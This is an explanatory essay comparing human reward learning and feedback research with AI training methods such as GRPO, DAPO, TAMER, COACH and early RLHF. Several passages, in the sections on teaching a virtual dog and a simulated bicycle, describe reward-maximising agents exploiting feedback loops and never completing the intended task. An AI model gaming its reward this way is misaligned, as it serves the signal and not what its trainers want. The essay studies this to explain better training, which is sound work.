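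The slow learning they found had a learning rate, α, of only about 0.0073 in the 87 healthy participants. At that rate, an estimate would need 315 rewards to close 90% of the gap to the correct value, compared with 22 at α = 0.1. Small differences in value can still affect behaviour if the rule that turns values into choices amplifies them. The usual rule, softmax, makes the probability of each choice proportional to e^(βV), where V is the choice's value. With β = 25, the setting in Collins's models, and starting values of 1/3, ten rewards at this learning rate would raise the correct key's value only from 0.33 to 0.38, but would raise the probability of choosing it from 33% to 62%.

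Drugs don't separate the two processes cleanly either. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* describes an experiment with two drugs that affect dopamine, and as the title indicates, dopamine can improve both.

A different approach is to let a neural network find whatever pattern best predicts people's choices. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) did this with 862 people who repeatedly chose among four options whose payoffs drifted over time. For people whose data were not used to fit the models, the best conventional reinforcement learning model predicted 60.6% of choices and a flexible network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% by chance.

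The researchers then let the reinforcement learning model use any update rule, but still limited it to one running value per option and a tendency to repeat or switch. It reached only 60.8%, and the rule it learned was close to the ordinary one. The shortfall therefore came from how little the model stored rather than from its equation. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that people keep a richer record of the past than a few running values. Still, the conventional model captured 82% of the network's improvement over chance, which helps explain why researchers have found it useful for so long.

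### Planning

Memory and habit can both work without an understanding of cause and effect. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published the two-step task, which tests whether people also plan. In a typical version, the player chooses between two spaceships that fly to two planets. The first ship goes to the red planet on 70% of trips and the blue planet on 30%, and the second ship does the reverse. On each planet the player makes another choice that may earn a reward, and the chances of reward change slowly.

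Trials on which a ship goes to its less usual planet help distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose the first ship takes a player to the blue planet and the player wins. A model-free learner credits the ship and takes it again. A model-based learner switches to the second ship, because it goes to the blue planet more than twice as often. People's behaviour looked like a mixture of the two, and many researchers took the balance between them as a measure of how much each person plans.

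Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged that interpretation in 2020. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the choices became almost entirely model-based. They also showed that a learner who plans with a mistaken idea of how the task works can look like a mixture of planning and model-free learning, and that many participants misunderstood the task. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* concludes that two categories are too few to describe what people do. As Collins found in her task, a tendency that looks like simple reinforcement learning may come from something the model left out.

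### Which feature gets the credit?

All these tasks specify the options, but in ordinary life people have to work out which features of a situation matter. *Working memory as a representational template for reinforcement learning* gives the example of someone who gets an unusually quick reply to an email they sent. They could credit the time of day, the formatting or the subject line, and may choose whichever was on their mind. The paper proposes that the contents of working memory determine which features the slower process learns about.

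Such selection can greatly reduce the experience a person needs to learn. If objects vary in colour, shape and texture, with three possibilities for each, there are 27 objects. Someone who learns a separate value for each has to try all 27. Someone who attends only to colour has three values to learn, and learns something about all nine green objects from every trial with one of them. But a person who attends to the wrong feature may learn nothing useful, however many rewards they receive. This may be one reason people sometimes improve suddenly.

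People seem to favour features that change slowly when they learn from reward. In experiments by Noa Hedrich and colleagues, published in 2024, people earned more when the feature that predicted reward changed slowly and the irrelevant one changed quickly than when the speeds were reversed. Their learning rates seemed higher for the slow feature. This bias is sensible in a world where the ripeness of fruit changes over days and the light falling on it changes by the minute, but it will slow people's learning when the important feature changes quickly.

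### Learning more from good news

Many studies have found that people learn more from outcomes that are better than expected than from outcomes that are worse. A simple model represents this with two learning rates, α₊ for positive prediction errors and α₋ for negative ones. When people also see what the option they rejected would have given them, they learn more from that outcome if it is worse than expected. People therefore learn more from outcomes that confirm their choice.

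It is not necessarily a flaw. Consider an option that pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The estimate stops drifting when the average upward correction equals the average downward one:

p · α₊ · (1 − V) = (1 − p) · α₋ · V

V = p · α₊ / (p · α₊ + (1 − p) · α₋)

With equal learning rates, V settles around p. The next table shows what happens if α₊ is three times α₋.

| Chance of reward for the two options | Gap between estimates, equal rates | Estimates with α₊ = 3α₋ | Gap |
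|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 0.10 | 0.43 and 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 90% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.96 and 0.92 | 0.04 |

When rewards are rare, the bias makes both estimates too high but pushes them further apart, so a person who sometimes chooses carelessly will pick the better option more often. When rewards are common, it brings the estimates closer together and makes the choice harder. Romain Cazé and Matthijs van der Meer made this argument in 2013. Later simulations by Germain Lefebvre, Christopher Summerfield and Rafal Bogacz found that the confirming version of the bias, with feedback on both options, increased total reward in a wide range of tasks when choices were noisy. The bias works less well for someone who needs to know the actual probabilities, for instance to decide whether to play at all.

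A tendency to repeat choices may explain some of the evidence for the bias. Collins points out that a person with this tendency, whatever its cause, will look like one who ignores bad outcomes, and her habit process produces such repetition. But her best model also needed a weaker response to errors, so repetition doesn't explain the whole effect. In one of her datasets, people learned equally well whether they were trying to win points or avoid losing them, which suggests that learning depends on whether an outcome counts as a success, not on whether its number is positive.

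Johannes Schubert and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models showed a similar bias. When the models learned simple choice tasks from their input, with fixed weights, they learned more from better-than-expected outcomes. As in people, the effect reversed for options the model had not chosen. It disappeared when the task did not present the model as the one choosing. Small networks that the researchers had trained to learn such tasks efficiently showed the same pattern, so the language models needn't have copied the bias from human writing. These language models are now several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

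### Counterparts in AI systems

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) made an early case that machines could also combine fast and slow learning. It responded to the objection that deep reinforcement learning is too slow to model human learning, and described two faster methods. In episodic reinforcement learning, a system stores past situations with their outcomes and estimates the value of a new situation from the most similar stored ones, so one experience can affect its next choice. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network trains slowly on many related tasks until it can learn a new one through changes in its activity, with its weights fixed.

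Both methods rely on earlier slow learning. An episodic system has to learn which situations count as similar, and a meta-learning system has to learn what its tasks have in common. Similarly, a person who learns in one trial which key goes with a picture of a cat relies on having already learned what a cat is and what pressing a key does.

In-context learning in language models is now the most familiar example of the fast kind, but its resemblance to working memory is limited. Bera and colleagues estimated that people could hold about 2.7 pictures with their keys, while a language model's input can hold whole books. The network's strategy may also not fit the categories used for human learning. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to learn from reward within its input on navigation-like tasks. It stored partial calculations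 and retrieved them when it had to choose, which is neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning.

Other parts of the human system have closer counterparts. Training with PPO's critic depends on the gap between predicted and actual results, much as in dopamine theories, and world-model agents correspond to human planning. The habit process has a rough equivalent in a common training method where a language model produces many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Neither the imitation step nor the habit process uses reward. Imitation improves the model because the filter has already selected what to repeat, as working memory does in Collins's account.

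In a person, working memory and habit learning run at the same time, and working memory affects the lasting habit that forms. A correction in a language model's input, however, affects the weights only if a developer later trains on that conversation.

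## When does feedback help people learn, and when does it hurt?

In nearly every experiment described so far, researchers gave people accurate feedback and could assume it would help. Feedback is less dependable in schools and workplaces. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who had received feedback and people who had not, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback raised performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, enough to put a typical person who received it ahead of about 66% of those who didn't. But it lowered performance in more than a third of the comparisons. Neither chance differences between groups nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain so many bad results.

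### Attention and information

Kluger and DeNisi thought the harm depended on where feedback directs a person's attention. Someone who hears that their work fell short can think about the details of the task, how hard to try, or what the failure implies about them. Thinking about the details can improve the next attempt, while worrying about oneself takes attention away from the task.

Their comparisons across studies fit this idea. Feedback improved performance by 0.47 standard deviations when it posed little threat to self-esteem, but by only 0.08 when the threat was large. Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 without it. Like threats to self-esteem, praise can turn people's thoughts from the task to themselves. Feedback that showed people how they had changed since earlier attempts had a larger average effect, 0.55.

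*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) puts more weight on how much information the feedback contains. It combines 994 effects from 435 studies of students and finds an average effect size of 0.48, with 17% of the effects negative. Rewards and punishments had an average effect size of 0.24. Corrective feedback, which tells students whether they were right and what the answer was, had an effect size of 0.46. Feedback that also helped students manage their own attention, emotions or motivation while they worked had an effect size of 0.99.

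That last figure comes from only 42 effects, and feedback this detailed is close to a lesson. The other sizes are probably too high as well. The average effect was 0.63 in studies that measured students only before and after the feedback, but 0.42 in studies with a control group, presumably because some students would have improved without feedback. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations did, which suggests that disappointing results often go unpublished. Wisniewski and colleagues also discarded 35 extreme values, including several from an earlier review of music as a reward. One of those was an improvement of 12 standard deviations, and they could not work out how the reviewer had calculated it. The ranking of the three kinds of feedback is therefore more believable than the exact numbers.

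The two explanations are hard to separate because they often lead to the same prediction. "Well done" contains almost no information about the task and also draws attention to the person, so its weak effect fits both. The same overlap appears in the data that Wisniewski and colleagues collected, where 21% of the effects on motivation were negative. Of those, 86% came from rewards or punishments, which contain little information and can also make students feel controlled.

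### Can people get too much feedback?

For most of the twentieth century, researchers who studied movement skills thought that more feedback was better. According to a 1961 review, people did not improve without feedback, improved steadily with it and got worse when it stopped. But researchers usually measured performance during practice or just after it. When they began testing people a day later, some concluded that people learned better with less feedback.

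In 1984 Alan Salmoni, Richard Schmidt and Charles Walter proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis. It holds that feedback after every attempt helps a learner correct the next one, but the learner may come to depend on it and never learn to notice errors without help. Constant feedback should therefore improve performance during practice but weaken it once the feedback stops.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Winstein and Schmidt published in 1990. People spent two days learning to move a lever so that it traced a complicated pattern. One group received feedback after every attempt, and the other after half of them. Each day, the second group received feedback on the first 22 attempts and none on the next eight. After that, the number of attempts with feedback fell gradually from eight to two in each block of eight. On a test without feedback a day later,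 the group that had received less feedback was more accurate. The group with constant feedback had fallen back to about the accuracy of its first day of practice.

Schmidt and Shapiro, in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, got similar results when they withheld feedback and then summarised a whole set of attempts at once. They attributed the effect to over-reliance on feedback, and suggested it would matter for skills such as marksmanship, where a trainee eventually has to shoot without an instructor. In an article that made the idea widely known, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that performance in training can be a poor guide to how much someone has learned.

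Later research has not supported the guidance hypothesis very well. In *An Evaluation of the Autonomy Support Predictions and Recommendations in OPTIMAL Theory*, McKay (2020) had 72 people putt golf balls from behind a screen, so they could learn where a ball stopped only from the feedback. Half received feedback on every putt and half on a fading 50% schedule. The schedule made no significant difference during practice, on the next day's test, or at a new distance. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found that reducing feedback had no significant effect at any time point.

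Most of these experiments were too small to test the hypothesis, so their results don't refute it. A second analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covered 37 studies that averaged 31 people each. People who received feedback less often scored 0.21 standard deviations higher when tested after a delay and 0.06 higher when tested immediately after practice. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it could easily be due to chance. If the true advantage is 0.21, an experiment would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and McKay's golf experiment had about a one in seven chance.

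Individual experiments also conflict. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised a balancing task with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts, and only the 67% group improved. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) found that more feedback worked better for 20 people learning an arm movement with the help of sounds. The textbook rule that less feedback produces better learning is therefore not established, and any such effect is probably small.

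Schmidt and Bjork also argued that varied practice makes people perform worse in training but helps them later, when conditions change. McKay tested this with 128 people who threw darts with their weaker hand. Those who always aimed at the same target were more accurate during practice than those who rotated among three targets, but less accurate the next day at a target neither group had practised.

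### Feedback on every move of a puzzle

A lever movement lasts about a second, so feedback on it covers the whole attempt. In a longer task, feedback can also identify which steps were good, which makes credit assignment much easier. *Fostering Human Learning in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava, 2023) tested such feedback on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs to reach a given arrangement, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

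Five groups of 20 people each did ten puzzles with four disks and then five harder ones with five disks. An attempt failed if it took more than about one and a half times the minimum number of moves. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent to solve the puzzle and used its values to judge whether each move brought the player closer to the goal. The groups differed only in the help they received on the four-disk puzzles, and nobody received help on the five-disk ones.

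| Help with the four-disk puzzles | Four-disk puzzles solved | Five-disk puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 28% |
| "Good move +2" or "bad move −2" after every move | 91.5% | 41% |
| The same verdicts on request, at a small cost in points | 62% | 35% |
| A halfway arrangement to aim for first | 52.5% | 22% |
| A halfway arrangement and a verdict after every move | 94% | 54% |

The success rates with four disks overstate how much people learned from the verdicts. Each position allows only two or three moves, so a player can make a lot of progress by undoing any move marked bad. The five-disk puzzles are a better test, and people who had received verdicts automatically still did better on them. The halfway arrangement did not help players who got no verdicts, perhaps because they found it confusing to have two goals. When players had to give up points for verdicts, they seldom asked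 for them.

These results seem to contradict the guidance hypothesis, since feedback on every move left people better off after it stopped. But the five-disk puzzles came in the same session, while the hypothesis is about what people can do at least a day later.

The evidence for a lasting benefit is also weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Gupta and colleagues report 0.039 for verdicts alone and 0.0007 for verdicts with a halfway arrangement. We get similar values if we treat the 100 five-disk attempts in each group as independent, but they came from only 20 people. If we allow for that, the benefit of verdicts alone could well be due to chance, though the benefit of the combination is harder to dismiss.

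The researchers also wanted to know how people used the verdicts. They assumed that players turn values into choices by the softmax rule, and wrote Q for the value a player places on a move. They then compared four ways of using a verdict H, where k is the weight it carries:

| What the player does with the verdict | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Q |
| Treats it as evidence of where the move leads | Q + kH |
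| Treats it as a small immediate reward | r + kH, from which Q follows |
| Follows it and nothing else | kH |

Gupta and colleagues sorted the attempts into six sets by the location of the goal. In their more realistic version, where only eight positions could be rewarding in themselves, Q + kH fit best in all six sets by one standard criterion and in five by another that penalises extra parameters more heavily. When all 81 positions could be rewarding, kH fit best in every set by the stricter criterion. Models that treated the verdict as an immediate reward rarely fit better than models that ignored it. People therefore seem to understand "good move" as information about their long-term prospects rather than as an immediate reward.

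But, as Gupta and colleagues point out, the formula Q + kH could also mean that the verdict pushes a player towards a move without changing the value they place on it. We can't tell from people's choices while they are receiving verdicts whether they are learning or obeying. Schmidt and his colleagues tested people later without feedback because of the same problem.

### How hard should practice be?

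Learners also gain little from feedback when a task is much too easy or much too hard. A learner who always succeeds has nothing to correct, and one who can only guess learns little from being told that a guess was wrong. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, a 2019 paper by Robert Wilson, Amitai Shenhav, Mark Straccia and Jonathan Cohen, calculates the best difficulty between these extremes for a simple kind of task.

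Their learner has to sort examples into two groups, such as dots drifting left and dots drifting right. Let Δ be how far an example lies from the boundary between the groups, so that a small Δ makes it hard. The learner's perception is noisy, and its precision β is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of an error is

error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Learning increases β. The rate at which the error falls as β rises is

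Δ · φ(βΔ), with φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π)

For a very easy example, φ is close to zero, because the learner is nearly always right already. For a very hard one, Δ is close to zero, so a little more precision makes no difference. To find the best difficulty, we differentiate with respect to Δ and set the result to zero:

φ(βΔ) · (1 − β²Δ²) = 0

This gives βΔ = 1 and an error rate of Φ(−1), or 15.87%. The learner should be right about 84% of the time, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%.

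The exact error rate doesn't matter much, since by the same formula learning is still 93% as fast at 10% errors as at the best rate, and 89% as fast at 25%. It matters more to adjust the difficulty as the learner improves. As precision β grows, the best Δ shrinks, so examples that were ideal at first become too easy. Precision grows with the square root of training time if a teacher keeps making the examples harder, but if the difficulty never changes, it eventually grows only with the square root of the logarithm of time, which is much slower.

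The result assumes that the task has two possible answers, that the noise follows a bell curve, and that the learner improves by gradient descent, which means that it changes in whatever direction lowers its error rate fastest. With two other standard noise distributions, the best error rates are 18% and 25%. Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in simulations of artificial neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion, but they did not train any people. The result does not show that teachers should set every exam so that students get 85%.

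### Choosing tasks for AI systems

Group-relative training, such as GRPO, has a different optimum. If a model solves a task with probability p and gets a reward of 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This variance peaks at 0.25 when the pass rate is 50% and falls to 0.1275 at 85%. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the pass rate through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of the average reward with respect to θ then equals the variance, so a small change in θ raises the average reward most when the model succeeds half the time. GRPO weakens this effect by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a pass rate of 85%, the average size of an advantage is 71% of its size at 50%, while the variance is only 51% as large.

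GRPO learns nothing from a group whose answers all succeed or all fail. Such groups are also rarest when the success rate is 50%. The next table shows how often they would occur with 16 answers per group.

| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that all 16 answers get the same reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.003% |
| 85% | 0.1275 | 7% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 44% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 85% |

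Tasks with pass rates of 15%, 5% and 1% give the same figures, with failures in place of successes.

The two optima, 85% and 50%, are compatible because they apply to different kinds of task. Getting half the answers right is no better than guessing in a two-choice task, but it is far better than chance on a difficult maths problem. Learning that an answer is wrong also reveals the right answer in a two-choice task, whereas it leaves nearly every other answer to a maths problem possible.

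Several teams have used this arithmetic to choose training tasks. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a method called DAPO, which discards any question that the model gets right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt, and samples more questions until the batch is full. Adding this step to their other improvements raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%. The drawback is that the model still has to answer each question before DAPO can discard it.

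Other methods favour questions of medium difficulty for the model. Thomas Foster and Jakob Foerster proposed in 2025 to favour questions with a high p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a question. AdaRFT, from the same year, raises or lowers the difficulty to keep the average reward near 0.5.

But the best questions for the next update may not be the best for a whole training run. Benjamin Pikus and colleagues reported in 2025 that, with a fixed number of questions, training on those the model found hardest at the start produced larger gains than training on easy or medium ones. A question the model solves half the time may soon become too easy, while a harder one can remain useful for longer. Wilson's formula implies something similar about fixed difficulty. Training on hard questions works only if the model sometimes gets them right.

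### Which human findings have AI developers tried?

When Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009 to train networks on easy examples first, they cited the way people and animals learn. Recent methods for choosing the difficulty of training examples are based more on the mathematics of GRPO than on research on people, and their target pass rates are lower than the 85% rule's.

Varied practice has also been useful in robotics. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube in simulations that kept changing the cube's size, the friction and many other physical properties. The variation made training harder, but it helped the hand work in the real world, whose physics no simulation matched exactly.

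Developers have also tried fading help, though not in the way the guidance hypothesis describes. In 2024 Zhiheng Xi and colleagues trained language models to finish nearly complete solutions, then moved the starting point back until the models solved the whole problem. This gives a model some early successes on problems it could not have solved from the beginning. The method gradually removes the worked solution but still gives a reward after every attempt.

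In ordinary GRPO, the reward changes the weights only after an attempt is over, and the model never receives it as input. The model therefore cannot come to depend on seeing the reward, so giving it on fewer attempts would not be a good test of the guidance hypothesis. A coding agent that runs tests while it works is a closer match to Winstein and Schmidt's learners, because it sees the results before it finishes. If it has always had good tests in training, it may learn to make quick guesses and repair whatever fails, and then do badly on a project that has no tests. Developers could check this by training one agent with tests on every task and another with tests that gradually disappear, then comparing the two on tasks without tests. Nobody seems to have published that experiment as a test of the guidance hypothesis.

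Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is the hardest to apply to reinforcement learning, because a reward in GRPO is a number in a calculation and there is no self-esteem for it to threaten. Written criticism in a model's input could still distract the model from the task, but through a different mechanism from the one they proposed for people.

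## How do people use praise and criticism, and can a machine read them the same way?

What people learn from feedback also depends on what they think the teacher means by it. Suppose a two-year-old uses the toilet for the first time and gets a sticker. The parents may intend the sticker as an incentive, so that the child will want to earn another, or as a message that using the toilet was the right thing to do. Standard reinforcement learning treats feedback as an incentive, because a reward is just a number to increase. If people usually mean their praise as a message, a machine that treats it as an incentive may learn something they didn't want.

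### Training a dog to stay out of the garden

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to find out which of the two people have in mind. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid and should go up two squares, then right two squares, into the house. The other four squares are garden, which the dog should avoid. After each step, the teacher responds on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

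In the first experiment, 39 people responded to single steps by 24 different dogs, which between them made every possible move. The researchers added up each person's responses along a loop that goes up the path, right, down through the garden and back to the start. Four of the six steps are individually correct, because leaving the garden counts as correct, so a teacher who gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one gives the dog 2 points per lap. The real teachers gave 1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 gave more than zero. A dog that tried to collect as many points as possible would keep walking the loop and never enter the house.

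The loop is easiest to see with two squares. Suppose a teacher gives +2 whenever the dog steps onto the path and −1 whenever it steps off. Stepping off and on again earns 1 point every two steps, for ever. If γ is the discount on future rewards, the value of doing this, starting on the path, is

V = −1 + γ(2 + γV), so V = (2γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, V is 4.2, so a dog standing at the door will go in only if the teacher gives it more than 4.2 points for entering. With γ = 0.99, the reward has to be more than 49 points, and without discounting no finite reward is enough. The loop stops giving the dog a net gain only if γ is 0.5 or less, which means that the dog hardly cares about the future.

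Engineers have made the same mistake. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to prevent such loops. The designer gives every situation a score, Φ, and rewards the learner with γΦ(next) − Φ(now) for each step. Without discounting (γ = 1), the rewards around any loop add up to zero. In the two-square example, the penalty for stepping off the path would have to be 2 points instead of 1.

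The teachers did not avoid loops in this way, although they seem to have thought the dog could look far enough ahead to exploit one. When the researchers asked them afterwards, 35 of the 39 said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. By their own account, then, the dog would accept being scolded in the garden to get the praise on the path.

### What if the dog exploits the loop?

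Ho, Cushman and colleagues reported several more experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They first checked whether the loops came from mixing physical and verbal feedback. Forty people used only physical responses, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 used only scolding and praise. The feedback contained a profitable loop for 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second, so people seem to use physical and verbal feedback in much the same way.

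As a dog improved, teachers rewarded it less for what it already knew. In one experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that appeared to learn from them, although the researchers had fixed its moves in advance. When it walked the loop on the last day, the average reward was 0.67, and 24 of the 37 people gave more than zero. In a longer version, the dog behaved perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average reward was then 0.19, which could easily be chance, although people still rewarded the correct steps.

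The best test used learners that actually responded to feedback. In three experiments with 180 people each, every participant trained one of six programs for ten game days. Four programs were designed to maximise reward, and two treated each response as evidence about what the teacher wanted. The programs that treated feedback as evidence learned the whole route to the house. The reward-maximisers learned to stay on the path but often walked back and forth on it without entering the house. A simulated teacher that rewarded only entering the house and punished only mistakes could train all six programs, so the reward-maximisers were capable of learning the task.

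People hardly changed their feedback when the dog exploited it. They cut their rewards for the early steps no more than people training the other learners did, and in one experiment they gave slightly more to the programs that were best at planning. Those programs were also the hardest to train, because they found and exploited the loops fastest. The results were similar when the learner was a cartoon four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

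These findings are strong evidence that people don't design their feedback as a system of payments, but weaker evidence that they have a clear message in mind. In the first experiment, only 15 teachers followed the pattern that Ho and colleagues had predicted, praising correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even a step back towards the start. They may have been teaching the learner to stay on the path before teaching it to reach the house. Some people may also have intended their feedback as payment but failed to notice the loop, as the designers of the bicycle did. All the learners were cartoons on one small map, so we don't know whether parents and dog owners create loops like this in real life.

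Some evidence suggests that people receiving praise or criticism also look for a message in it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a painful one if it communicates disapproval. In earlier experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, people took praise badly and criticism well if they believed the teacher knew their ability. Such praise can suggest that the teacher expected very little. This could be one reason feedback with praise had such a small average effect in Kluger and DeNisi's review.

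### Reading feedback as evidence

A learner that treats feedback as a message can use Bayes' rule, as EMPA did to work out the rules of a game. Here the unknown is the teacher's target policy, π*:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Each f is one response from the teacher to action a in situation s. The learner estimates how likely that response would be if the teacher wanted π*. This requires an assumption about how teachers behave, for example that they usually praise correct actions and scold wrong ones.

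Imagine a dog in the middle of a large yard with a different place in each corner. The teacher wants it to go to one of them, but the dog doesn't know which. It assumes that 90% of the time, the teacher correctly praises steps towards the goal and scolds steps away from it.

| Possible goal | At the start | After praise for a step north | After praise for a step east | After a scolding for a step south |
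|---|---|---|---|---|
| House (north-east) | 25% | 45% | 81% | 89% |
| Shed (north-west) | 25% | 45% | 9% | 10% |
| Gate (south-east) | 25% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Pond (south-west) | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

After two evaluations, the house is nine times as likely as any other goal, although the dog has never been there. A reward-maximiser that keeps a separate value for each step would have learned only that two steps were rewarded and one was penalised, so it would still have to find the house by exploring.

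The dog in this example learns quickly because it considers only four goals and correctly understands how the teacher gives feedback, but neither condition is guaranteed. In Ho's experiments, one program considered all 2,592 possible policies for the nine squares, and the other considered only the 398 that would be best if each square were good, bad or neutral in itself. The second program had fewer policies to rule out, but people trained it more slowly in two of the three experiments. Praise on the path initially led it to conclude that the path squares were good in themselves, so it needed more feedback to learn that only the house mattered. A teacher who praises every step on the path causes a similar problem for the dog in the yard. If the dog turns back and still gets praise, it will conclude that the goal is behind it.

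### TAMER, COACH and SABL

Several algorithms for learning from a human trainer avoid the loop, each with a different idea of what feedback means. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published the first well-known one in 2009. Its name, TAMER, stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's evaluation, H, of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

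H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α(h − H(s, a))

Here h is the evaluation the trainer gave. This is the simple error-correcting rule for values, except that H includes nothing about the future. The real program adjusts the weights of a function, so it can also predict evaluations in new situations. TAMER never adds up evaluations over time, so a lap's total of 2 points doesn't affect its choices. It steps off the path only if it predicts that the trainer will like that step.

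People trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was averaging about 66 lines per game. Other learning programs had cleared almost none by then, though the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands after thousands of games. In 2018 Garrett Warnell and colleagues combined TAMER with a deep network, and 15 minutes of feedback were enough to train it to play Atari's Bowling better than people. DeepMind's 2015 program had far more practice, but it had only the score to learn from, while TAMER's trainers could see which moves were good.

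Ignoring the future also means that TAMER can't learn that an unpleasant step leads somewhere good, so the trainer has to guide it through every part of the task. When people praise every step on the path, steps forward and steps back can earn the same praise, which leaves TAMER no basis for choosing to go forward.

A second problem is that people change their standards. Suppose a trainer praises a correct action three times with +1, then stops because the learner obviously knows it. With α = 0.5, TAMER's prediction rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88. If the program counts silence as 0, its prediction then falls to 0.44, 0.22 and 0.11, and it may soon switch to another action even though the trainer was satisfied with this one.

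James MacGlashan, Mark Ho and colleagues tested how much people's standards shift in a 2017 paper on COACH. Their participants all saw the same final performance by a virtual dog, but the dog had previously done worse, equally well or better. People who had watched it improve gave more positive feedback. COACH therefore treats feedback as a comparison with what the learner currently does, which is the advantage in policy-gradient training:

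θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

This is the ordinary policy-gradient update with the trainer's feedback f in place of the calculated advantage. It makes praised actions more likely and criticized actions less likely. Silence (f = 0) leaves the policy unchanged, so a trainer can stop praising without undoing what the agent has learned.

The researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER failed on the behaviours that the trainer taught by building on an earlier one. This was a demonstration by experts rather than a trial with ordinary users, so it is little evidence of how COACH would do with the inconsistent feedback that most people give.

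Silence can also be informative. In 2014 Robert Loftin and colleagues published strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), an algorithm that infers what a trainer's silence means. Some trainers mostly scold mistakes and let correct actions pass without comment, while others mostly praise correct actions and ignore mistakes. SABL uses the probabilities that the trainer says nothing after a correct action (μ₊) and after a wrong one (μ₋). If we ignore errors in the trainer's feedback, silence multiplies the odds that an action was correct by μ₊/μ₋.

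| Kind of trainer | μ₊ | μ₋ | Effect of one silence on even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scolds | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% likely that the action was correct |
| Comments equally on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | Still 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% likely that the action was correct |

A second version of the algorithm estimates the two probabilities during training, so trainers don't have to describe their style. In trials with human trainers, both versions learned faster than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. In these trials, the program only had to learn which action was right in each of several situations. For tasks with longer sequences of actions, Loftin and colleagues used simulated trainers, which behaved much as the algorithm assumed.

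### Comparing clips instead of judging every step

All these algorithms need someone to watch the learner as it acts, which is practical for a few minutes of Bowling but not for millions of attempts. Developers can get more out of human feedback by using a reward model in place of people, asking people only about the cases that would teach the system most, or combining the feedback with other data, such as text or recordings that nobody has rated.

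In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the first two in the work that led to modern RLHF. A person watched two clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model then learned to assign a reward to every moment so that the totals, R, predicted the choices:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A's total predicted reward is 1 point higher than clip B's, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. If it is 3 points higher, the model predicts 95%. Meanwhile, the learner practised with the predicted rewards, and people compared new clips as its behaviour changed.

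The researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nobody had written a reward function for backflips, and a good one would have been hard to write. On a set of standard robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of training on the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed.

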